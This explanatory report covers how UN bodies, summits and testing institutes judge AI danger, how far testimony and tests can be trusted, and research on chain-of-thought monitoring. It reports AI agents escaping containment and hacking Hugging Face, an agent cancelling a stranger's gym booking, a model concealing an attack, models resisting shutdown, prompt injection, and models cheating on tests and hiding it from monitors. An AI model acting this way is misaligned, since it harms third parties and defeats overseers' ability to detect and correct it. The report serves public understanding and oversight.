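# How International Bodies Assess Whether Advanced AI Systems Are Dangerous

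## The international bodies that consider AI danger and what each can decide

Several international bodies now consider whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where states and others discuss how to govern it. The Security Council also debates the subject. A series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 brings governments together with AI companies, and older organisations such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, have added AI to their work. Judging the danger is difficult for all these bodies because the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems know far more about them than any outsider does.

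The work became more pressing between May and July 2026, when AI systems in training and tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published that September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's panel of 40 appointed experts.

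### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the models that qualify change quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by mid-2026, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel") (2026). Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models.

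An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. For example, an agent can log in to an airline's website and buy a ticket, rather than just answer a question about flights as a chatbot would. Most of today's agents consist of a general-purpose model plus software that lets it browse the web, run code or operate a computer, so the same model can be used in both a harmless product and a hazardous one.

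An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It can be as simple as a list of exam questions or as elaborate as a mock computer network that an agent has to break into. The Panel notes that the companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. The Panel's September brief, in a passage that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes it from an ordinary mistake. A system that gives a wrong answer for lack of knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent, but more competence can make things worse when a system is misaligned, because it gets better at planning for the wrong goal.

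Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* gives a small example, in which an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the gym permits, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such cases are an alignment problem but warned against treating every one as "rogue AI".

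### Three questions that debates run together

When a diplomat asks whether AI is dangerous, the question may be about the technology as a whole. The evidence for an answer then comes from fraud statistics, laboratory studies and incidents at many companies. The Panel's preliminary report works mostly at this level, and concludes that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slow-improving risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". That conclusion does not help determine whether a particular system, such as a translation app, is dangerous.

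Judging whether a particular AI system is dangerous requires evidence about that system. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Anadolu, in the most serious case Anthropic's Mythos model used fake accounts to pose as real people and gain access to a service for use in attempted cyberattacks, then tried to conceal what it had done. These findings, even if entirely accurate, are compatible with most AI being harmless.

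To call a system trustworthy for a stated use, somebody has to show that it works well enough in that job, with those people around it. It isn't enough that nobody has found a danger. The Panel gives examples from medicine. General-purpose AI cuts the time clinicians spend on paperwork, but people also consult the same systems about their symptoms, where a factual error can do real harm. In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. An existing care network made sure that patients got follow-up treatment, so trust in that case applies to the whole arrangement, including the clinics.

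Mixing up these questions leads to bad arguments both that AI is safe and that it is dangerous. Evidence that a model cannot help build a weapon does not show that it is fit to advise patients, and one company's accident does not establish where AI as a whole is heading. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separates what the Hugging Face incident shows from possible future developments. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, its term for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut off an autonomous AI system. It also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

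### Capability, tendency and setting

The word "dangerous" can describe a system's capabilities or its tendencies. A dangerous capability is something harmful a system can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, though defenders can use the same skill to find the flaw and patch it. A dangerous tendency is harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, the Panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

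How dangerous a setting is depends on which accounts the system can use, which networks it can reach, and what text it takes in. Coding agents, for example, often read documentation and code written by strangers. According to studies that the Panel cites, attackers who hid instructions in that material got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Attackers can't use this method against an agent that never reads outside material.

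Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, gives the same three conditions for humans to lose control of a system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to do so. He thinks all three were present at OpenAI. Misuse requires only a capable system that follows instructions, because a criminal can supply the goal. Isolation can compensate for a lot of bad behaviour, but only while it holds, and it failed in the OpenAI tests. A regulator would therefore want to know more than whether a model is dangerous, including what its surroundings allow it to do.

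### The bodies and their powers

The United Nations Charter and General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the powers of the UN bodies. The Assembly used the resolution, titled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), to create both the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI governance. The other organisations work under their own treaties or without one.

| Body | Membership | Legal power | Decision rule | Typical output |
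|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Makes recommendations to states; creates UN bodies and approves the UN budget | One vote each. Two-thirds of those voting on "important questions", including peace and security; a simple majority on the rest (United Nations Charter, Art. 18) | Resolutions |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Investigates disputes, determines threats to peace, binds all UN members | Nine votes; outside procedural matters these must include the concurring votes of the permanent members (United Nations Charter, Art. 27) | Debates, resolutions |
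| The Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | None over states or companies | No voting rule in the resolution (UN General Assembly); "broad consensus" for the first report (Panel) | Annual report, thematic briefs |
| Global Dialogue | Governments and other interested parties | None; a forum for discussion | No voting rule; the Co-Chairs draft the summary (UN General Assembly) | Co-Chairs' summary |
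| Expert group on autonomous weapons | States that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Proposes text; only the states themselves can turn it into law | Consensus | Reports, draft elements of an agreement |
| AI summits since Bletchley | Governments the host invites, with companies and researchers | None | Each government chooses whether to endorse a text | Declarations, voluntary commitments |
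| Network of national AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies from several countries and the EU | None of its own; each institute has what its government gives it | Voluntary cooperation | Joint tests, shared methods |
| OECD | Mostly high-income states | Binding decisions and non-binding recommendations; its AI principles are a recommendation | Mutual agreement of all members (Art. 6 of its founding convention) | Principles, statistics, incident monitoring |
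| G7 | Seven large economies, with the EU taking part | None; it has no founding treaty | Agreement among the leaders | Communiqués, a voluntary code for AI developers |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Treaties that bind the states that ratify them, including one on AI | Two-thirds of votes cast among ministers' representatives to adopt a treaty text; ratification is up to each state | Treaties, recommendations |

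Responsibilities are not neatly divided among these bodies, especially on military matters. The UN General Assembly confined the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, while the expert group in Geneva has worked on autonomous weapons for over a decade. A military planning tool that is not itself a weapon fits neither mandate. South Korea and the Netherlands lead a separate initiative on military AI, which several countries mentioned in the Security Council's debate of September 2025, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute.

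The UN's newer bodies are also provisional. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may decide whether they continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at its eighty-second session. Before that, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to deliver its next annual report to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

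### Statements, findings and decisions

Most of what these bodies produce is political statements, in which governments set out what they think or intend. On 21 September 2026, for example, 22 countries declared on the sidelines of the General Assembly that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They also called on states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Such a statement is not binding, and it is weak evidence about AI, although it is good evidence of what the 22 governments were willing to sign.

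A scientific finding is a conclusion about the facts, and its weight depends on the evidence and the people who vouch for it. In its brief on Hugging Face, for example, the Panel concluded that stopping the agents' activity does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. The Panel reviewed options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but gave no probability of disaster and made no recommendations. No UN official or government had to approve the text, which protects the science but also means that no government has to act on it.

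The same governments and organisations are often behind both kinds of output. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a series of scientific reports, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the latest one. The independent experts who wrote it kept full discretion over its content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A document's label can also be misleading. The entry on the Hugging Face break-in in the OECD's public incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is an AI-generated summary, although it looks like an official finding. It carries a notice that nobody should report it as the view of the OECD or its members.

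A binding decision creates a legal duty. A state takes on such a duty when it ratifies a treaty. The Security Council can impose one on every UN member at once, because they all agree under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly can decide matters inside the UN, such as the creation of the Panel, which it adopted without a vote and which took effect immediately. But it can only make recommendations to states, so even a unanimous vote that an AI model must be switched off would not oblige any government to switch it off.

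### No standing power to judge a system

None of the bodies in the table has a standing power to examine a particular AI system and rule it safe or unsafe. The Security Council comes closest. Under Article 34 of the United Nations Charter, it may investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and under Articles 39 and 41 it may determine that a threat to the peace exists and order states to cut economic relations or communications. These powers could in principle cover an AI system, but the Council would decide case by case whether there was a threat to peace, not whether a model was fit for release. It would also need the agreement of its permanent members. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that one of them, the United States, told the Council in September 2025 that it rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI".

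The UN General Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research, and gave it no right to demand documents from a company or to test a model. This mandate is much more modest than the aim UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave for the Panel in New Delhi, to "make human control a technical reality", as reported in AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). For the Hugging Face brief, the Panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research organisation METR and the wider literature.

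National institutes test individual systems, as the British one did with Mythos, but their network cannot license or ban anything. National regulators have legal powers within their own borders, and the EU has them within its own market.

The people who build a frontier model are mostly the ones who judge whether it is safe enough to release. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The Panel points out that developers define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier model even if a company gave them one.

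## What testimony can establish, from company executives to the AI system itself

A body that cannot test an AI model can still question the people who build it. The UN Security Council heard outside witnesses on AI at formal meetings in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. The witnesses included company executives, university scientists and the co-founder of a company that AI agents had attacked. Testimony is quick and inexpensive to gather, but the Council has few ways to check whether it is true.

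### How a witness reaches the Security Council

A different member chairs the Security Council each month, and often uses its turn to promote a theme. South Korea planned an AI meeting as the "signature event" of its month, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information.

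The invitation is a formality. In December 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, cited the rule, read out two names and declared the matter decided, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, proposed a whole list of speakers at once and nobody objected, according to the UN transcript of *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

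The choice of witnesses matters because the Council hears so few. During the US presidency, they were the chief AI scientist of Meta, an American company, and a Stanford professor. One of the two witnesses during South Korea's presidency was Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, who told the Council that she had grown up in South Korea. All three are eminent, but another chair might well have picked people with different views.

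Each witness makes a prepared statement. The chair then speaks for their own country, and the other states follow, mostly with prepared statements of their own. A state can ask a witness a question, but the witness doesn't have to answer or even stay. In 2024, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li spoke by video link and apologised that she would have to leave later.

If a company tells the Security Council that its model is safe, nobody there can insist on knowing which version it tested, what the tests found or who outside the company has seen the results. In court, a witness swears an oath and risks prosecution for lying, a judge can order people to produce documents, and the opposing lawyer can ask how the witness knows. The Council's weakness extends beyond AI. In 2003 the United States used the same chamber to present confident claims about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be false.

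A parliamentary inquiry has more power to obtain evidence. OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary hearing in Australia in October 2026, a few weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that one of its agents had infiltrated an Australian government website. The Indian Express reported that the agent had reached non-public files there. Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and order them to produce documents. They can take evidence on oath but often don't, because misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament whether or not the witness is under oath. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, an individual can be imprisoned for up to six months for contempt, and a corporation can be fined up to A$25,000.

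That fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and a summons is hard to enforce against someone in California. Still, a committee member who gets a vague answer can ask again, and the evasion goes on the record.

The Council also meets informally. It held an "informal interactive dialogue" about AI on 2 September 2026, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). Such meetings leave more room for questions, but they are private and produce no official record, so nobody outside the room can check what a witness claimed.

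### What witnesses told the Council from 2023 to 2025

The witnesses in July 2023 were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark said that techniques researchers once used to teach a system old computer games now produced systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat. He also said that an AI system that helps people understand biology might help them build biological weapons, and that there were no standards for testing AI systems for misuse or safety, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

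A delegate could quickly have checked Clark's claim about games, which rests on published research, and his claim about missing standards. Checking his claim about weapons would have required trying to get dangerous biological help from the best models, which few people outside the companies could do properly in 2023. The UN's summary of his speech contains no test results for that claim.

Zeng told the Council that current AI systems process information without really understanding it, so people cannot rely on them as responsible agents. He added that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. Measurement can't settle the first claim until people agree on what "understanding" means, and the second is a forecast without a date or probability.

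Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much more optimistic in December 2024. He said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or that it significantly increased threats compared with search engines and textbooks. He said current systems "cannot really reason and plan". He predicted that more intelligent ones would probably arrive within a decade or two, and would remain under human control because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as unbreakable laws would shape ours.

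LeCun also told the Council that people had downloaded Llama, the family of models that Meta gave away, 650 million times since mid-2023 and had built 85,000 other models from it. Outsiders can partly check figures like these on public platforms. His claim about planning looks weaker now, given that OpenAI's agents planned and carried out a break-in less than two years later. He could reply that this still isn't really reasoning, but then his claim depends heavily on what "really" means. Nobody could check his claim about guardrails, because neither the guardrails nor the systems they would control existed yet.

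Li made fewer factual claims. She said that the cost of computing power and data had concentrated AI development in a few companies and countries, and she proposed an international network of research hubs. She also acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand the scale of known risks such as disinformation.

Within eighteen months, the Council had heard one expert warn of extinction and another say there was no evidence of an existential risk from current AI. Both statements can be true, since Zeng was also talking about the future. But a government deciding how worried to be would have wanted to hear the two men question each other, which the format doesn't allow.

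In September 2025, before he became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, Yoshua Bengio told the Council that some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years if trends continued. He also said that scientists do not know how to design AI that will never harm people and always follow instructions. That claim covers the whole field, so a single working method would refute it. Choi said that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English, which anyone can test by asking the same questions in two languages.

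Bengio also said that OpenAI had just concluded that hallucinations, the falsehoods that chatbots make up, are unavoidable with currently known designs. He was probably referring to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025). The paper argues that ordinary training produces such errors. But a model can avoid them by declining to answer when it is unsure, and OpenAI's own summary treats the idea that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception. Bengio, though very well informed, had overstated the finding, and no one was responsible for correcting him.

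### The session of 23 September 2026

The 2026 meeting, held two months after the attack on Hugging Face, had the most prominent witnesses so far. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face appeared alongside Bengio, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

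Two Chinese companies had also been invited. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said that DeepSeek would brief the meeting and that Moonshot was among the other Chinese firms invited. One source warned that plans could change at the last minute. On the day of the meeting, Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, still expected both to speak, but the article was published when it was still morning in New York.

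It seems that neither did. After the meeting, a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published in the financial daily 证券时报 as *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, named four invited speakers: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Reuters also counted three companies, and a Chinese state agency would have little reason to leave out a Chinese one. Only the Council's official record could settle the matter completely.

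The absence left a gap because, according to The Straits Times, heads of leading Chinese AI developers have rarely said in public whether they think their systems could deceive people or evade control. The Council therefore heard about the risk of losing control from only one side of the industry.

Amodei, who spoke by video link, made the most alarming claims of the three executives. He said that AI could help terrorists create biological weapons and that models' capabilities could grow faster than their developers' ability to control them. He warned that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe.

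Outsiders can't do much with that promise because it doesn't specify a test result that would make Anthropic slow down. The company could release its next model on schedule and say that no delay had been necessary. His requests to governments were more concrete. Hürriyet Daily News's *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Those incident reports would provide a record to check future testimony against.

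Altman spoke mostly about who should make decisions about AI. He said the most important ones "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He also warned that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions that people no longer understood. These are mostly opinions and predictions, and an investigator could verify almost none of them.

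Altman could have addressed a much more specific matter, the allegation about OpenAI's agent that Albanese made in New York the same day, while the Council was meeting. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* adds that the agent had got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary committee questioning Altman would surely have asked about this, and could have called for the agent's activity logs.

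Delangue's testimony to the Council was closer to evidence in the ordinary sense, because each part of it can be checked. He said that OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, Hugging Face, and that it had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because that model faced fewer restrictions than comparable US tools. Hugging Face has records of the attack, and OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' role. Anyone with access to a Chinese and an American model could try similar defensive requests on both and count the refusals.

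Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, and said the race was the product of their own choices. His first statement goes further than the Panel he co-chairs, which did not predict a severe loss of control. He may be right, but a delegate who quoted him as "the UN panel" would attribute to 40 experts a judgement they had not made.

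The session produced no international agreement, according to RMF24, and the United States rejected any global regulatory scheme.

### Four tests for a witness

People were weighing testimony long before there were computers. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume advised suspicion when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few, and when they have an interest in what they affirm. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, took up the harder case of a layperson facing experts who disagree. Such a person cannot judge the science directly, but can look at the experts' track records, their interests and what other experts think. For a diplomat listening to a witness on AI, this comes down to four tests:

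- **Knowledge:** does the witness understand the subject well enough to be right about it?
- **Access:** has the witness seen the evidence about this particular system, such as logs and unpublished test results?
- **Interest:** what does the witness gain or lose if people believe the claim?
- **Corroboration:** does anything that doesn't depend on the witness support it?

A company executive has better access than any other witness. Altman can find out almost anything about an OpenAI model by asking his staff, though he may only know what they choose to tell him. He also has an enormous financial interest in the answer, and his own company holds most of the evidence that could corroborate him. An executive's general assurance is therefore weak evidence, but a specific statement with documents attached can be very strong.

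An independent scientist is in nearly the opposite position. Bengio knows the research as well as anybody, but he has not run OpenAI's internal tests. Scientists also have interests. In 2025 Bengio told the Council about LawZero, his nonprofit for building safe AI, and argued that the world needs many more such projects. He was open about this interest, which helps, but it is still a reason to examine the studies he cites as well as his conclusions.

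In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the clause. People don't usually take that kind of risk for a belief they don't hold, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right about where AI was heading, because sincere people can make bad forecasts, and an employee who leaves in protest may have seen little of the company beyond one team.

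Confidentiality makes employees' claims hard to corroborate. *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI* (2024), an open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies to let staff take their concerns to regulators and independent experts. Several signed anonymously, which protected them but stopped readers from checking what they knew and had seen. No witness at the Council's four AI meetings spoke as a current or former employee raising concerns about their company.

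The victim of an incident, like Delangue, knows what happened on their own systems and usually has the records to prove it, but can't see the attacker's side. Hugging Face could establish that agents broke in, but not what in their training led them to do so. Delangue also had a commercial interest in part of his account. His company hosts openly available models, and his claim that restrictions on American tools hampered its defence makes those models more attractive. That claim needs separate checking, whereas OpenAI has itself confirmed that its agents carried out the attack.

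Agreement among witnesses adds evidence only if they are independent of one another. Xinhua reported that all four witnesses in 2026 thought the rapid development of AI brought risks. Bengio's panel, however, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, so his testimony on the July attack partly repeats theirs. Goldman makes the same point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong.

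### When a company warns about its own product

People who hear Amodei's speech may conclude that he means it, since no chief executive would talk down his own product without a reason. Courts use a version of this argument. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify if the statement was so damaging to their own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true.

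However, a warning may not damage the company at all. Investors and customers hear that its product is extraordinarily powerful, and the company looks responsible. The warning can also lead to rules that a rich company can afford and a small competitor can't. Lederer's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* reports that in 2023 Clark told the Council it could not trust the handful of big technology companies leading the race to guarantee the safety of their systems. His own company, Anthropic, was then young and competing with much larger ones.

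Countries also suspect each other's motives. According to The Straits Times, Chinese state media dismissed the American calls for a slowdown in 2026 as a "Cold War playbook" for preserving US dominance. On this view, the warnings serve the US government as well as the companies.

People often overstate this reply. A motive for saying something isn't evidence that it is false, and Amodei could profit from his warning and still be right. Reassurance can be just as self-serving. In one speech, LeCun told the Council that AI posed no existential threat and asked governments not to let regulation hinder open models, which his employer was giving away.

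The weight of a statement depends on how much more likely the witness would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the danger was 50% likely should move only to about 53% after hearing the warning. Suppose also that a company would admit to a particular break-in 50% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it had not. Someone who thought the break-in was 50% likely should move to about 98% after hearing the admission.

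Executives' speeches to the Council mostly resemble the warning. Amodei risks little by saying that AI could endanger humanity, and he has said similar things for years. OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents attacked another company resembles the admission, because it exposed OpenAI to regulators, lawsuits and angry customers, and because Hugging Face could have contradicted it. A diplomat would learn more from an executive by asking what has gone wrong at the company in the past year than by asking whether AI is dangerous.

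### The AI system as a witness

In July 2023 the AI for Good summit, a UN event in Geneva, held a press conference with nine humanoid robots. A journalist asked one of them, Ameca, whether it intended to rebel against its creator. Ameca answered that its creator had been nothing but kind and that it was happy with its situation. Another robot, Sophia, said that humanoid robots could lead more effectively than human leaders, then praised cooperation between humans and machines after its creator disagreed. According to the Associated Press, the organisers did not specify to what extent people had scripted the answers.

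Later that month, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, the Swiss representative, Pascale Baeriswyl, quoted the robot Ameca's statement from the event that it was "only a matter of time before we see thousands of robots like me". She used the quote as a rhetorical opening, not as evidence, but the UN's account of the meeting includes it alongside the statements of the human witnesses. It is not reliable evidence about Ameca. An engineer could have typed it, or a language model could have produced it because it resembles what robots say in stories.

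Today's language models give far more sophisticated answers than earlier systems, but a developer can train a model to say that it is safe, that it has feelings or that it has none. The model first learns to produce text from human writing, and the developer then trains it further to give the kinds of answers the developer wants. To check whether the model's statements about itself are true, researchers need to compare them with a fact about the model that they have established in some other way.

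Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, report a simple mismatch of this sort in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced the internal computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the sum, it gave the usual human explanation, the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of describing these two pathways.

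In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) looked for cases where a model's report about itself might be accurate. He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings, and almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none.

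This result is real, since the model could not have got the answer from the text of the conversation, but the model succeeded only one time in five under conditions tuned to help. The same technique could also make the model's account of itself false. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer, the model normally said it was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier processing, it tended to accept the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it.

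Reports about feelings are even harder to use. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, adjusted a model's internal features associated with deception and role play. Turning these down made the model much more likely to claim that it had experiences, and turning them up made such claims rarer. The model's denials may be a trained performance, or the adjustment may have changed its general style of answering. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has an independent measure of a model's experience to compare the reports with.

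### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought, before giving an answer. A person or a second model can read this text for signs of trouble, which may work better than asking the model about itself afterwards.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that makes the case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Its dozens of authors, including Bengio, come from rival companies, government and universities. Their main argument is that on hard tasks a model needs written text as working memory, so some of its plan has to appear in the text if it can't do the whole calculation internally. Monitoring gives no protection when the harmful act is easy enough to need no writing.

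Evidence from OpenAI supports the idea. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read the chain of thought caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that was given only the actions and final answers. The cheating model had often written its intention plainly in its chain of thought.

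The researchers then tried to train the cheating away by penalising the model whenever the monitor found cheating in its written reasoning. The cheating fell at first, but with enough training the model went on cheating and stopped writing about it. A developer who trains a model to produce respectable-looking reasoning may therefore unintentionally destroy evidence that regulators could have used.

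Written reasoning can also leave things out without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, showing that the model had used it, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

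Some hints suggested wrongdoing, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving the correct answer. Claude mentioned such hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. The team also trained models in settings where a trick earned full marks. The models used the trick on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

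The two groups of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can easily use a multiple-choice hint without writing anything down, whereas cheating on a long programming task takes planning. Reading the reasoning therefore works best for catching complicated misbehaviour, which is also the kind that worries the UN panel most. But finding no misbehaviour in the reasoning doesn't prove there was none, because the reasoning may omit the step an investigator is looking for.

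OpenAI has also tried to train models to admit misbehaviour. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-5 write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the model's reward on the main task. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke the rules and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

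The 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have hidden more than one violation in five.

These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. Korbak and colleagues warned that written reasoning might become less readable as developers trained models more heavily on results alone or adopted designs that reason without words. They wanted developers to measure readability and publish the findings. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This is good testimony by the four tests, because it came from the organisation with the best access, concerned a specific system, and was unflattering to the product.

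A model's testimony about itself is much less reliable by the same tests. Its knowledge of itself is patchy, and what it says is shaped by whatever its training rewarded rather than by self-interest. Outsiders usually can't inspect what that training rewarded. A model's statement that it is safe is almost no evidence of safety, because a developer could train a dangerous model to say the same thing. An admission is more useful, since it can point an investigator to a particular file or network connection. But models can confess to things that never happened, so the investigator still has to verify the admission.

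## What test results can and cannot show about a system's danger

An investigator can test a model instead of asking the model or the company whether it is dangerous. Other people can repeat a test, which usually makes the result better evidence than a statement. But a result holds for the conditions of the test and may not hold under others. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall, and both findings are probably correct.

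Technical evidence about danger comes in four main kinds, which answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What goes in | What comes out | What may be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A model, a task, tools and a budget of computing time | A success rate, or the hardest task solved | The system can do at least this much under these conditions |
| Test of tendency | A situation in which the model could misbehave, run many times | The share of runs with misbehaviour | How often it misbehaves in situations like this one, if it acts the same when nobody is testing it |
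| Uplift trial | People whom researchers assign at random to work with or without AI | The difference in how many succeed | How much this AI helps people like these with tasks like these |
| Monitoring after release | Logs, alerts and incident reports from real use | Cases of harm, and a rate if somebody knows the number of uses | What has already happened, as far as the monitoring can detect it |

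### Capability tests

METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, has an AI agent attempt them, and calculates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This figure, called the 50% time horizon, is based on how long the tasks take people, so it does not show how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

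When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

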